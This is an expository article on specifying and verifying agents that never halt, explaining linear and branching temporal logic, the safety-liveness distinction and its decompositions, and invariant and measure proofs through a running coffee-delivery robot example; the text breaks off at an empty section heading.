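# Specifying and verifying the behaviour of agents that never halt

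## Agents that never halt and the language used to describe them

Many programs are designed never to halt. An operating system, a traffic-light controller and a robot that fetches things around an office all run in a loop and react to whatever arrives, and if one of them stops, something has usually gone wrong. In formal verification, computer scientists try to prove that a program meets a written specification. If the program never halts, the specification has to describe behaviour that goes on forever, and the proof has to cover all of it. Computer scientists usually write such specifications in temporal logic, a small formal language with operators for words such as "always" and "eventually". The main question in the subject is which requirements on endless behaviour can be stated precisely, and which of those can be checked.

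The older notion of correctness compares a program's input with its output. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, observed that this suits programs with a beginning, an end and some computation in between, but leaves out operating systems and real-time programs, "for which halting is rather an abnormal situation". A program is partially correct if its output is right whenever it starts on an acceptable input and reaches its exit. It is totally correct if it also always reaches its exit. An endless loop never exits, so it is partially correct with respect to every output condition and totally correct with respect to none. Neither form of correctness can therefore distinguish a robot that endlessly delivers coffee from one that endlessly spills it on the carpet.

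The same difficulty arises in logics made for robots. Claßen and Lakemeyer (2008), in *A Logic for Non-Terminating Golog Programs*, work with Golog, a programming language for agents in which logical axioms define what each action requires and what it changes. They write [δ]α for "α holds after all possible executions of the program δ", but this expression is defined over finite executions only. A program that loops forever has none, so [δ]α is vacuously true for every α. For example, "after the program, the queue is empty" and "after the program, the queue is not empty" are both true. The companion expression ⟨δ⟩α, "some execution ends with α true", is false for every α. De Giacomo, Ternovska and Reiter (2019), in *Non-terminating processes in the situation calculus*, describe the same obstacle in the original semantics of Golog, which relates the situation where a program starts to the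 situation where it finishes, because an infinite loop has no final situation. Both groups instead follow a program step by step and examine what holds during its execution.

Developers now also keep agents built on language models running for long periods, but most of the evidence about them still comes from tasks that end. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed work published up to the end of August 2026 and found substantially stronger evidence for completing bounded episodes than for managing obligations over weeks or months. One benchmark in their review, τ-bench, judges a customer-service agent by the final state of a database, which is again the input-output notion of correctness. Dou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Large*, distinguish a long-horizon task, which ends once its single objective is settled, from a long-lived setting,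 where preferences, rules and past decisions outlast any one task. They report that agents have run for tens of hours on one hard task, though progress often levelled off. Shen (2026), in *Neither Layer Alone*, lists assumptions that are safe within a session but fail over a longer deployment: that stored facts are fresh, that repeating an action does no harm, and that the goal is still valid. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a 23-day deployment, with 19 days in operation, in which an agent carried context from one session to the next, and calls its own evidence limited. Even a flawless record over those 19 days would cover only the start of what an agent with no end date might do.

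### A robot that delivers coffee

A small example makes the definitions easier to follow. De Giacomo, Ternovska and Reiter invented it for a workshop in 1997, in a manuscript that stayed unpublished until 2019. Their robot travels between a coffee machine and people's offices and keeps a queue of up to 100 requests. Claßen and Lakemeyer dropped the travelling and left the length of the queue open, as a fixed number k. Their robot runs this loop:

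```
repeat forever:
    if the queue is not empty:
        select the first request, from person p
        pick up coffee
        bring it to p
    otherwise:
        wait
```

The model has five actions, and its state consists of the contents of the queue and whether the robot is holding coffee. At the start, the queue is empty and the robot is not holding coffee.

| Action | Possible when | Effect |
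|---|---|---|
| requestCoffee(p) | the queue has a free place | p's request joins the end of the queue |
| selectRequest(p) | p's request is first in the queue | that request leaves the queue |
| pickupCoffee | the robot holds no coffee | the robot holds coffee |
| bringCoffee(p) | the robot holds coffee | the robot no longer holds coffee |
| wait | always | none |

The robot controls four of these. The action requestCoffee is exogenous, which means that it belongs to the environment and the robot can neither cause nor prevent it. Claßen and Lakemeyer represent the office as a second endless process that issues requests, and interleave its actions with the robot's, one at a time and in any order. A request can therefore arrive after the robot picks up a cup and before it delivers it.

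In this model of the robot, requestCoffee is impossible when all k places are taken. A colleague who wants coffee at that moment cannot request it, so "every request gets an answer" is a weaker promise than "everyone who wants coffee gets some".

Both papers put two questions to the robot. Is every request eventually selected? And can it happen that no request ever is?

### Runs, prefixes and properties

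Pnueli models a system as a set of states, a relation that links each state to its possible successors, and an initial state. The scheme is general enough that he lists programs for driving robots among its instances. A *run* is an infinite sequence of states or actions that begins at the start and obeys the relation at every step. It is the complete behaviour of an agent that never halts. One run of the coffee robot begins like this:

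wait, requestCoffee(Sue), selectRequest(Sue), pickupCoffee, requestCoffee(Bill), bringCoffee(Sue), selectRequest(Bill), …

The robot has infinitely many runs, because the office can send its requests at different moments and in different orders.

Atomic propositions are simple statements used to describe a run, each of which is true or false at each position. Position 0 is the initial state and position i is the state after i actions. For the robot, request(p), select(p), pickup and bring are true at a position if the named action has just happened, while *empty*, *full* and *holding* describe the queue and the robot's hands. Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) represent each position as the set of propositions true at it, so a run becomes an infinite word whose letters are such sets.

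A *prefix* is a finite initial piece of a run. Bollig points out that anyone watching a system only ever sees a prefix. The first five actions listed above form a prefix that ends with Bill's request and has endless continuations. In those that the robot's program allows, Bill gets his turn. If a robot had a worse program, the same five actions could begin a run in which Bill waits forever.

A *property* is the set of runs that count as acceptable. For example, "the robot never picks up coffee while it is already holding some" is the set of all runs in which that never happens. An agent satisfies a property if every run it can produce is in the set. An agent that can produce even one unacceptable run among infinitely many violates the property, however unlikely the requests that lead to that run.

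### Linear temporal logic

Each run is infinite and most agents have infinitely many, so nobody can specify a property by listing the runs that have it. Temporal logic gives finite descriptions, using operators that come from philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic*, Arthur Prior invented tense logic largely to deal with determinism, divine foreknowledge and human freedom. Pnueli's 1977 paper brought a fragment of tense logic into program verification, with two operators: F, "at some future moment", and G, "at every future moment". He changed the logic by counting the present as part of the future. Vardi's *From Church and Prior to PSL* (2008) traces the path from the logicians of the 1950s to PSL, which by 2003 was an industrial standard for specifying properties.

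The obvious alternative is to mention times explicitly: for every time t₁ at which Sue asks, there is a time t₂ ≥ t₁ at which the robot selects her request. Pnueli had tried this in earlier work and came to think it too powerful a tool for the purpose, since it hides which features of time an argument really needs. *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* (1982) adds the practical complaint that such formulas grow complicated and tend to obscure the underlying ideas. In Pnueli's notation the sentence about Sue becomes

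G(request(Sue) → F select(Sue)).

Explicit times did let Pnueli rank specifications by the number of time variables they need. An invariant, a condition that holds at every moment, needs one. The sentence about Sue needs two. Orderly service needs four: if Sue asks and Bill asks later, there is a moment when Sue gets her turn and no earlier moment when Bill gets his. F and G can't express such orderings, and linear temporal logic (LTL) in its present form adds X, "at the next step", and U, "until". Hans Kamp had already proved in 1968 that "until" and its mirror image for the past, "since", can together express anything first-order logic can state about the order of moments on a line of integers, with any number of time variables.

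The syntax of LTL fits on one line. A formula φ is an atomic proposition p or has one of four compound forms:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

"Or" and "implies" are abbreviations in the usual way. So are the other two temporal operators: F φ stands for *true* U φ, and G φ stands for ¬F ¬φ, "at no point does φ fail". A formula is true or false at a position i of a run. An atomic proposition is true at i if it belongs to the state there, negation and conjunction work as in ordinary logic, and the temporal operators look ahead:

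| Formula | True at position i when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | φ is true at i + 1 | X request(Sue): the next action is a request from Sue |
| F φ | φ is true at some j ≥ i | F select(Sue): sooner or later the robot selects a request from Sue |
| G φ | φ is true at every j ≥ i | G(full → X ¬request(Sue)): Sue's request never comes directly after a full queue |
| φ U ψ | ψ is true at some j ≥ i, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including j | ¬select(Bill) U select(Sue): Sue gets a turn, and Bill gets none before it |

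An agent satisfies φ if φ is true at position 0 of every run the agent can produce, so each formula defines a property in the sense given above. Textbooks differ slightly; Bollig takes as basic a stricter "until", whose second argument must hold at a strictly later position, and then defines X φ as "*false* until φ". No position satisfies *false*, so there can be no positions in between, and φ must hold at the next step.

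Formulas with different operators can sound alike in English, but the robot may satisfy only one of them. It satisfies G(pickup → (holding U bring)), which means that once the robot picks up a cup, it holds it until it delivers it. The "until" also requires that delivery eventually happen, so a robot that held the same cup forever would violate the formula. The robot does not satisfy G(pickup → X bring), even though delivery comes straight after pickup in its program, because a request can arrive between the two actions.

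Nesting G and F gives two more patterns. G F *empty* is true of a run in which the queue is empty infinitely often. F G *empty* is true if the queue eventually becomes empty and stays empty. The robot guarantees neither. If the queue has room for at least two requests and a new one arrives whenever a place comes free, the queue may never be empty again once it has filled.

The sentence about Sue is an instance of the most common pattern, the response property G(request → F answer). A run satisfies it if every request is answered at the same position or a later one. The formula does not require a separate answer for each request, so if Sue asks twice and the robot then selects one of her requests, that selection satisfies the formula for both. The coffee robot does handle each request separately, because each has its own place in the queue, but a specification that must rule out merged requests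 needs propositions that distinguish Sue's first request from her second.

### All continuations and some continuation

LTL handles the first of the two questions about the robot. The second, "Can it happen that no request is ever selected?", is about whether at least one such run exists, whereas an LTL formula is satisfied only if it holds on every run. Lamport (1980), in *"Sometime" Is Sometimes "Not Never"*, distinguished logics of linear time, such as Pnueli's, from logics of branching time, in which each state has a tree of possible futures.

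The standard branching logic is computation tree logic (CTL), which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced in 1981. It adds two quantifiers over the continuations of a state, A ("on all continuations") and E ("on some continuation"). In CTL every temporal operator comes directly after one of these quantifiers, and a formula is true or false at a state, independently of any particular run. E X request(Sue) is true at a state if Sue could be the next to act, which for the robot means whenever the queue is not full. E F *full* is true at the start, because a burst of requests could fill the queue. A F *full* is false there, because the office might stay quiet. A G φ means that φ holds at every state the agent can reach.

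Three combinations suffice to define the rest: E X, E G and E with U. Claßen and Lakemeyer use the corresponding equivalences in their own logic:

- A X φ is ¬E X ¬φ: no next step leads to a failure of φ.
- A G φ is ¬E(*true* U ¬φ): no continuation ever reaches a failure of φ.
- A(φ U ψ) is ¬E(¬ψ U (¬φ ∧ ¬ψ)) ∧ ¬E G ¬ψ.

The last formula excludes both ways in which "φ until ψ" can fail, since φ might stop holding before ψ holds, or ψ might never hold. CTL*, which Emerson and Joseph Halpern defined in 1983, drops the pairing rule and lets quantifiers and temporal operators mix freely, so it contains both LTL and CTL.

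The logic of Claßen and Lakemeyer generalises CTL*, with one addition that suits programs. Their A and E range over all sequences of actions whatever, including ones that no sensible robot would perform. To speak only of what a given program δ can do, they write δ for "on all runs of δ" and ⟨⟨δ⟩⟩ for "on some run of δ". With δ as the robot's loop interleaved with the office's requests, the two questions become:

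- δ G(request(p) → F select(p)), for every person p: on all runs, whenever p asks for coffee, the robot later selects a request from p.
- ⟨⟨δ⟩⟩ G ¬∃p select(p): on some run, the robot never selects anyone's request.

Claßen and Lakemeyer state that both formulas hold for the coffee robot. The two are compatible. Under the first formula, any request in a run would force a selection, so the runs that make the second formula true are exactly those in which nobody ever asks for coffee.

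## Sorting commitments into safety and liveness

The coffee robot can break its commitments in two different ways. If it picks up a cup while already holding one, it breaks a rule at a particular moment, and nothing it does later can repair that. If it never answers Sue's request, there is no such moment, because at every point in the run it might still have answered later.

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, drew this distinction for programs with several processes running at the same time. A safety property states that "something will not happen", and a liveness property that "something must happen". Lamport later recalled that he was generalising the work of Robert Floyd, who in 1967 had shown how to prove partial correctness and termination for ordinary programs. Few multiprocess algorithms were supposed to terminate, so Lamport needed broader notions.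 Both words already had technical meanings in the theory of Petri nets, a graphical model of concurrent processes, and he warned in a footnote that his meanings were only somewhat similar. Today people usually say that a safety property rules out a "bad thing" and a liveness property requires a "good thing".

### What a prefix can settle

Alpern and Schneider (1985) turned the slogans into definitions in *Defining Liveness*. Here α is a prefix, β is an infinite continuation, and αβ is the run consisting of α followed by β.

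- P is a **safety property** if every run outside P has a prefix α such that αβ is outside P for every β.
- P is a **liveness property** if for every prefix α there is some β such that αβ is in P.

Here β ranges over all infinite sequences of states, including those that no robot could produce. The classification therefore depends only on the commitment, and a designer can make it before anyone has written a program. "The queue eventually holds 200 requests" is a liveness property, even though a robot with 100 places in its queue will never satisfy it. Lamport (2025) likewise cautions in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* that a prefix alone does not rule out an event, although someone who knows the program can often tell that the event will never occur.

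The definitions of safety and liveness are less symmetrical than the slogans. A bad thing must be discrete, meaning that there is an identifiable point by which it has happened. It must also be irreparable. Alpern and Schneider derive this from the word "never", because if a run could recover from the bad thing, the property would not have forbidden it. A good thing need not happen at a particular point. For example, G F *empty* requires the queue to be empty infinitely often. The good thing here is an infinite collection of moments spread over the whole run, so no finite number of them is enough.

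A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. If the robot must select Sue's request within ten steps, then after the tenth step we can see whether it has failed. Lamport wrote that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. Deadlines are an exception, because an idle robot misses them. The newsletter Computer Things, in *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020), goes slightly too far in stating that a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties, since it lists deadlines under safety itself. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, give the classic example of how a program can satisfy a safety property by doing nothing useful. A specification requires that two processes never use a shared resource at the same time, but its author forgets to require that each process eventually gets to use it. A program that never lets either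 process use the resource meets this specification.

Lamport's formal definition of safety differs from Alpern and Schneider's in one detail. He counts a prefix as satisfying a property if the run that repeats its last state forever satisfies it, and calls a property safe if a run satisfies it exactly when all the run's prefixes do. This works only for properties that are unaffected by repeating a state, which excludes "the queue changes at every step". Alpern and Schneider count that as a safety property, since the first step without a change violates it permanently. Under Lamport's definition, no prefix would satisfy it.

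### Distance between runs

Both definitions have a geometric reading, which Alpern and Schneider credit to the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin. It uses a distance between runs, which is small if an observer has to watch for a long time to tell them apart. In Manna and Pnueli's version, two different runs are 2⁻ʲ apart, where j is the first position at which they differ. Runs with the same first twenty states are at most 2⁻²⁰ apart, and runs that differ at once are at distance 1.

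Once we have a distance between runs, a series of runs can have a limit. For example, suppose Sue asks for coffee in every run of a series, and the robot waits one step before selecting her request in the first run, two steps in the second, three in the third, and so on. These runs get closer and closer to their limit, the run in which the robot waits forever. Each run in the series satisfies F select(Sue), but the limit does not.

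A set is closed if it contains the limits of all convergent sequences of its members. The set of runs that satisfy F select(Sue) is not closed, as the example shows. The safety properties are exactly the closed sets. Suppose that P is a safety property and that runs in P converge to a run σ. Every prefix of σ is then a prefix of some run in P, so no prefix of σ makes a violation certain, and σ is in P. Conversely, suppose that P is closed and σ lies outside it. If every prefix of σ had a continuation in P, those continuations would converge to σ, and P would contain σ. Some prefix of σ therefore has no continuation in P, as the definition of safety requires.

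A set of runs is dense if every run has members of the set arbitrarily close to it. Two runs are close when they share a long prefix, so a set is dense exactly when every prefix has a continuation in the set, which is the definition of liveness. A set that is both closed and dense contains every run, so the only property that is both safe and live is the trivial one that permits everything.

### Splitting a property in two

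Many commitments are neither safety nor liveness properties, but by Alpern and Schneider's best-known theorem, each is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The proof is short, and Manna and Pnueli's version needs no topology. Let P be any property, and call a prefix *hopeless* if none of its continuations is in P. Let S be the set of runs that have no hopeless prefix, and let L be the set of runs that are in P or have a hopeless prefix.

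1. S is a safety property. A run outside S has a hopeless prefix, and every other continuation of that prefix has it too, so all of them are outside S.
2. L is a liveness property. Take any prefix. If it is not hopeless, it has a continuation in P, and hence in L. If it is hopeless, all its continuations have a hopeless prefix, and so all of them are in L.
3. The intersection of S and L is P. A run in P has no hopeless prefix, so it is in both sets. A run in both sets has no hopeless prefix, because it is in S, and so it can only belong to L by being in P.

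In topological terms, S is the closure of P, the smallest closed set that contains it. Lamport describes it as the strongest safety property that P implies. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) proved the theorem another way in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*. They first collected the runs that some finite prefix confirms are in P, then showed that no prefix can confirm membership in the rest of P, and finally took complements throughout. They also checked every step in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

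"Until" is the standard example. The formula ¬select(Bill) U select(Sue) requires that Sue get a turn and that Bill get none before her. A prefix is hopeless if the robot has selected a request from Bill and none yet from Sue. S is therefore "Bill gets no turn before Sue", which a run also satisfies if neither of them ever gets one. Alpern and Schneider take F select(Sue) as the liveness part. The construction in the proof gives a weaker property, "Sue or Bill eventually gets a turn", because L also admits the runs in which Bill gets a turn before Sue. Either choice works, because if Bill gets no turn before Sue and one of them eventually gets a turn, Sue must get hers first.

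Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck classified "until" as liveness in 1985. Alpern and Schneider disagreed in *Recognizing safety and liveness* (1987), arguing that Bill taking a turn before Sue is plainly a bad thing. In the same paper, they used a mechanical procedure to split total correctness into partial correctness (the safety part) and termination (the liveness part), the two notions that Lamport had set out to generalise.

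### A second theorem and a dispute about the definition

*Defining Liveness* proves in its second theorem that, as long as there are at least two different states, every property is also the intersection of two *liveness* properties. So the fact that every commitment can be split into safety and liveness doesn't show that these are its basic ingredients.

Any property P is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided there are at least two states. Let a and b be different states, and let Lₐ and L_b be the sets of runs that eventually stay in a forever and in b forever, respectively. Both are liveness properties, because any finite prefix can be continued by repeating a or b forever. Adding runs to a liveness property gives another liveness property, so "P or Lₐ" and "P or L_b" are liveness properties too. No run can eventually stay in a forever and also in b forever, so the runs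 that satisfy both "P or Lₐ" and "P or L_b" are exactly those in P.

Applied to the robot, the construction splits a simple rule into two contrived requirements. The rule that the robot never picks up a second cup is equivalent to requiring both "the robot obeys the rule, or everything eventually freezes with an empty queue" and "the robot obeys the rule, or everything eventually freezes with a full queue". No prefix can refute either requirement alone, but together they form an ordinary safety property, which a single action can violate.

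We therefore learn nothing about a commitment from the fact that it can be written as a combination of liveness properties. An author who checks each clause of a long specification and finds only liveness properties also cannot conclude that the whole specification is a liveness property. If every clause is a safety property, however, the whole specification is too, because an intersection of closed sets is closed. The first theorem is more informative than the second because its safety part, S, is not arbitrary. A run violates S exactly when its violation of P becomes certain at some point in the run.

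Plotkin had already proved a version of the second theorem for properties expressible in temporal logic, and he was unhappy with the definition of liveness for a related reason. He thought the intersection of two liveness properties should also be a liveness property, but under this definition two liveness properties can contradict each other. For example, F G *empty* requires a queue to eventually become permanently empty, and F G ¬*empty* requires it to eventually become permanently nonempty. Any finite prefix can be extended to satisfy either property, but no run satisfies both.

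Alpern and Schneider kept their definition and examined two stricter ones. *Absolute liveness*, which Prasad Sistla had proposed, requires that the property contain at least one run and that attaching any run in the property to any prefix give another run in the property. This excludes the response property, G(request → F answer). A run in which nobody asks for coffee satisfies it, but if that run follows a prefix ending with Sue's request, Sue never gets an answer. *Uniform liveness* requires only that some single continuation satisfy the property when attached to any prefix. Alpern and Schneider's counterexample requires B to eventually hold forever if A holds at the start, and to eventually be false forever otherwise. Every prefix has a continuation that satisfies this property, but no single continuation works for all prefixes.

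The example of the two queues also supports Alpern and Schneider's definition. F G *empty* and F G ¬*empty* are both absolutely live, and therefore uniformly live, so neither of the stricter definitions would have removed the conflict that bothered Plotkin. A looser definition would be no better, because it would have to admit a property with a hopeless prefix, and reaching a hopeless prefix is exactly what Alpern and Schneider mean by a bad thing. They conceded that nobody can prove a formal definition of so vague an idea correct, but theirs has become the standard one. Amjad and colleagues point out a serious rival reading of Lamport's phrase "something must happen", under which a finite prefix has to be able to confirm that it has happened.

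### Six classes of commitment

That rival reading is one of the classes in a finer classification by Manna and Pnueli. Alpern and Schneider's definition of liveness covers "Sue gets coffee once", "Sue always gets coffee in the end" and "the queue is eventually never full again", which make quite different demands. Manna and Pnueli classify properties by how often something detectable on a prefix has to occur. In their canonical formulas, p and q are *past formulas*, which depend only on the present position and earlier ones, so the prefix up to that position determines whether they hold.

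| Class | Canonical formula | A run satisfies it if | Commitment for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | G p | p holds at every position | G(holding → X ¬pickup): the robot never picks up a second cup |
| Guarantee | F p | p holds at least once | F select(Sue): Sue gets at least one turn |
| Obligation | G p ∨ F q, or several such formulas joined by "and" | p holds at every position or q holds at least once | G ¬request(Sue) ∨ F(request(Sue) ∧ F select(Sue)): if Sue ever asks, she gets at least one turn afterwards |
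| Recurrence | G F p | p holds infinitely often | G(request(Sue) → F select(Sue)): whenever Sue asks, she later gets a turn |
| Persistence | F G p | p holds at every position from some point on | F G ¬full: eventually the queue is never full again |
| Reactivity | G F p ∨ F G q, or several such formulas joined by "and" | p holds infinitely often or q holds from some point on | G F request(Sue) → G F select(Sue): if Sue keeps asking forever, she gets infinitely many turns |

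Some of the robot's formulas are equivalent to a canonical one without looking like it. The least obvious is the response property, G(request(Sue) → F select(Sue)). A run satisfies it exactly if there are infinitely many positions at which no request from Sue is pending, which has the form G F p. Names for the class of properties of this form vary. Manna (2009), in *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5*, calls it "response".

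Three of the commitments in the table promise Sue an answer, but they differ in how many of her requests the robot may ignore. The obligation lets it stop serving her after one cup. The recurrence property, G(request → F answer), doesn't let it ignore any, although one answer can cover several repeated requests. The reactivity property lets it ignore any finite number. Manna and Pnueli warn against taking this literally. The robot can't find out whether Sue will ask infinitely often before deciding whether to serve her, so any sensible design has to make a real attempt at every request.

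Obligation strictly contains safety and guarantee, recurrence and persistence each strictly contain obligation, and reactivity strictly contains all the other classes. A property is in both recurrence and persistence exactly if it is an obligation property. Negation turns safety properties into guarantee properties and recurrence properties into persistence properties, and vice versa. Within obligation and within reactivity, allowing one more conjunct always makes new properties expressible. Manna and Pnueli report that every LTL formula is equivalent to a reactivity formula, so the classification covers all of LTL.

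A class can contain both liveness properties and properties that are not liveness. F select(Sue) is a guarantee and a liveness property. The formula ¬select(Bill) U select(Sue) is also a guarantee, because a finite prefix suffices to confirm it, but it is not a liveness property. Manna and Pnueli therefore call the two classifications orthogonal. They combine the two in the result that any property in a class other than safety is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property *of the same class*. This holds because L consists of P and the runs with a hopeless prefix. Those runs form a guarantee property, and adding a guarantee property to a property in any of the five classes other than safety gives a property in the same class.

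Plotkin's conflict is between two persistence properties, F G *empty* and F G ¬*empty*. Two liveness properties in the recurrence class cannot conflict in this way, because a single run can satisfy both. Any finite prefix can be extended until the condition of one property holds again, then until the condition of the other does, and so on forever. A specifier who promises every colleague an eventual answer, and promises nothing about how things settle down in the end, can therefore keep adding such promises without contradiction, although a particular robot may still be unable to keep them.

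### Placing a new commitment

A specifier can sort a commitment into safety and liveness by trying to violate it. An example is G(pickup → (holding U bring)), the rule that the robot holds each cup until it delivers it.

1. *Look for a violation that no prefix settles.* List the kinds of run that violate the commitment, and ask of each whether some prefix makes the violation certain. If the answer is always yes, the commitment is a safety property. The robot can drop the cup, which a prefix settles. It can also hold the cup forever, which no prefix settles. The commitment is not a safety property.
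2. *Look for a hopeless prefix.* If there is none, the commitment is a liveness property. Here there is one, since after a dropped cup no continuation helps.
3. *If both searches succeed, split the commitment.* The safety part forbids the hopeless prefixes: the robot does not let go of a cup before delivering it. What remains is G(pickup → F bring), that every pickup leads to a delivery.
4. *Ask how often the good thing must occur.* It may have to occur once, once if something else occurs, infinitely often, or permanently from some point on. A delivery after every pickup is a response property, so it belongs to the recurrence class.

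Alpern and Schneider's 1987 paper gives a mechanical procedure for the first two steps. The procedure starts with a Büchi automaton for the property, a finite machine that reads a run one state at a time and accepts it if the machine passes through certain "accepting" states infinitely often. It deletes every machine state that cannot lead to an accepting one, then makes all the remaining states accepting. The altered machine can reject a run only by getting stuck at an identifiable point. The property is a safety property if the altered machine accepts the same runs as the original, and a liveness property if it accepts every run.

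The machine for Sue's response property needs two states, "nothing pending" and "pending", and only the first is accepting. It has a transition for whatever happens next, so it never gets stuck. If we make both states accepting, it accepts everything, so the property is a liveness property. Software can also do the finer sorting. Spot, a temporal logic library, has a function that returns a formula's class in Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy.

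Manna and Pnueli also proposed using the classes as a checklist against forgotten requirements. For each class, the specifier asks whether the system needs a property of that kind and whether the specification already includes it. This would have caught the missing promise in their shared resource example. A checklist can't show that a specification is complete, and they offer it only as a partial remedy.

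### Invariants and decreasing measures

Safety and liveness properties call for different proofs, which is why Lamport originally separated them. A safety proof uses an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that every possible action preserves. By induction, the condition holds at every position of every run.

For example, suppose the robot must never pick up a second cup while holding one. "The robot has not picked up a second cup so far" does not work as an invariant by itself, because it does not rule out a second pickup at the next step. If the state also records the robot's place in its program, the stronger condition that *the robot is holding coffee exactly when its next action is a delivery* does work. At the start, the robot holds nothing and is at the top of its loop, where delivery is not next. Waiting and selecting a request leave its hands empty and lead to a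 point where delivery is still not next. Picking up coffee makes delivery the next action, and delivering it leaves the robot's hands empty again. A new request from the office changes neither what the robot holds nor its place in the program. The condition therefore always holds, and since the robot picks up coffee only when pickup is its next action, it never does so while holding a cup.

Finding the stronger condition takes most of the ingenuity in a safety proof. Lamport's 1977 example was a buffer with b places, where one process puts in messages and another takes them out. To show that the number n of messages always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b, he had to attach a separate condition to each point in both programs, covering the moments when a process has moved a message but not yet updated its counter. He then had to check that no step of one process could make a condition of the other false.

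An invariant cannot establish that something eventually happens. For that, the proof needs a *measure*, a quantity that falls with each step until the good thing occurs and that cannot fall forever. Natural numbers are the simplest choice. Suppose that Sue has a request in the queue, and let

- a be the number of requests ahead of hers,
- c be the number of actions the robot still needs to finish its current round (2 before a pickup, 1 before a delivery, 0 at the top of the loop), and
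- f be the number of free places in the queue.

The measure 6a + 2c + f falls with every action until the robot selects Sue's request. A pickup or a delivery lowers c by one, so the measure falls by 2. When the robot selects a request ahead of Sue's, a drops by one, c rises from 0 to 2 and f rises by one, so the measure changes by −6 + 4 + 1 = −1. A new request joins the end of the queue and takes a free place, which lowers f by one. The robot cannot wait, because the queue is not empty. Since the measure never goes below zero, the robot must select Sue's request after finitely many actions.

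This argument depends on the queue being limited. If the queue had unlimited places, the office could send requests forever without the robot ever acting, and no measure would decrease. Lamport noted in 1977 that executions in which only one process ever moves do not invalidate safety proofs, but that a liveness proof must exclude them. Excluding them requires a fairness assumption.

Alpern and Schneider proved in 1987 that the two methods match the two kinds of property, for properties that a *deterministic* Büchi automaton can represent, one that never has a choice of transition. For a safety property, an invariance argument is enough. For a liveness property, the proof also needs a measure that falls for as long as the automaton could otherwise avoid its accepting states forever. In Sue's case, the measure must fall for as long as her request is pending. The restriction to deterministic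 automata leaves out persistence properties such as F G ¬full, which need an automaton that can guess when the queue has been full for the last time. By the time the paper appeared, Alpern, Schneider and other researchers had extended the approach to persistence properties.

Lamport's 2025 book defends proving liveness, even though nobody will ever observe a whole infinite run: "In theory, liveness is useless; but in practice it's useful." A program that provably terminates might still take a billion years. But a program that never terminates will certainly not do so in time, proving eventual termination is usually easier than proving a time limit, and the proof shows what has to happen on the way. For the coffee robot, the proof that Sue will eventually get her turn also limits how many actions can come before it. If the queue has 100 places and she takes the last one just before the robot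 picks up someone else's coffee, the measure starts at 6 × 99 + 2 × 2 + 0 = 598, so she waits for at most 598 actions.

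## Commitments that cannot be judged one run at a time

If an agent satisfies a commitment that is a set of runs, so does any agent whose possible runs are a subset of the first agent's. A programmer therefore cannot break such a commitment by narrowing the robot's choices. Some natural commitments can be broken this way, so no set of runs can represent them.

### What remains possible

An example is the promise that an empty queue, the robot's starting state, always remains reachable. In CTL this is AG EF *empty*, which means that from every state the robot can reach, some continuation leads to an empty queue. The coffee robot satisfies this because the office could stop sending requests, and the robot would then work through the queue. It does not satisfy G F *empty*, because the office could also keep the queue non-empty forever.

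Katoen (2007), in *CTL, LTL and CTL∗*, uses two small systems to prove that no LTL formula is equivalent to a formula of the form AG EF a. The proof works for two simplified robots whose queue has a single place:

- Robot A starts with an empty queue and waits until a request arrives. It can then either select the request, which empties the queue again, or wait, which leaves the request pending.
- Robot B is the same, except that it can only wait once it has a request.

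Suppose some LTL formula φ were equivalent to AG EF *empty*. Robot A satisfies AG EF *empty*, so all its runs would satisfy φ. Every run of robot B is also a run of robot A, so robot B would satisfy φ too. But robot B can never empty its queue after a request, so it violates AG EF *empty*, which contradicts the equivalence. The argument uses only the fact that LTL formulas describe sets of runs, so no other logic of single runs can express AG EF *empty* either.

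Katoen also gives a test, due to Clarke and Draghicescu, for whether a CTL formula has an LTL equivalent. The test is to delete all the quantifiers from the formula. If the result is not equivalent to the original, no LTL formula is. AG EF *empty* becomes G F *empty*, and the coffee robot satisfies the first but not the second, so AG EF *empty* has no LTL equivalent. AG AF *empty* also becomes G F *empty*, but Randour's *Formal Methods for System Design* (2021) proves that these two are equivalent.

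CTL, in turn, cannot express some LTL properties. Suppose the coffee machine can fail at most once, at an unpredictable time, and a technician then repairs it permanently. Every run satisfies F G *works*, because the machine either never fails or works forever after the repair. The obvious CTL version, AF AG *works*, is false. On the run without a failure, the machine could still fail at any moment, so the run never reaches a state from which the machine keeps working on every continuation. No other CTL formula is equivalent to F G *works* either. For every n, Katoen describes two systems that no CTL formula of length up to n can distinguish, although only one of them satisfies the LTL formula. Some CTL* formulas, such as A F G *works* ∨ AG EF *empty*, have no equivalent in LTL or CTL.

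*A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) extends safety and liveness to branching time. It treats a property as a set of infinite trees, each containing all the possible futures of one system. An unfinished piece of a tree can have every branch cut at some finite depth, or only some branches cut and the others left infinite. This gives two kinds of liveness. A property is *universally live* if every piece of finite depth can grow into a tree with the property, and *existentially live* if this is also true of pieces that contain infinite branches.

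AF select(Sue) is universally live, since Sue can still get a turn on every branch after any finite depth. It is not existentially live, because one infinite branch on which Sue never gets a turn is enough to violate the property. AG EF *empty* is in the same class for the same reason. Among safety properties, the universally safe ones guarantee that nothing bad happens on any branch, and the existentially safe ones guarantee at least one branch on which nothing bad happens.

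Safety and liveness each have a universal and an existential form in branching time, which gives four pairings. Manolios and Trefler prove that for three of them, every branching-time property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property of the paired forms. The fourth pairing, universal safety with existential liveness, fails for AF select(Sue). No finite-depth piece of a tree rules this property out, so the only universally safe property that contains it is the trivial one, which every tree satisfies. The liveness property would then have to be AF select(Sue) itself, which is not existentially live.

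### Comparing several runs

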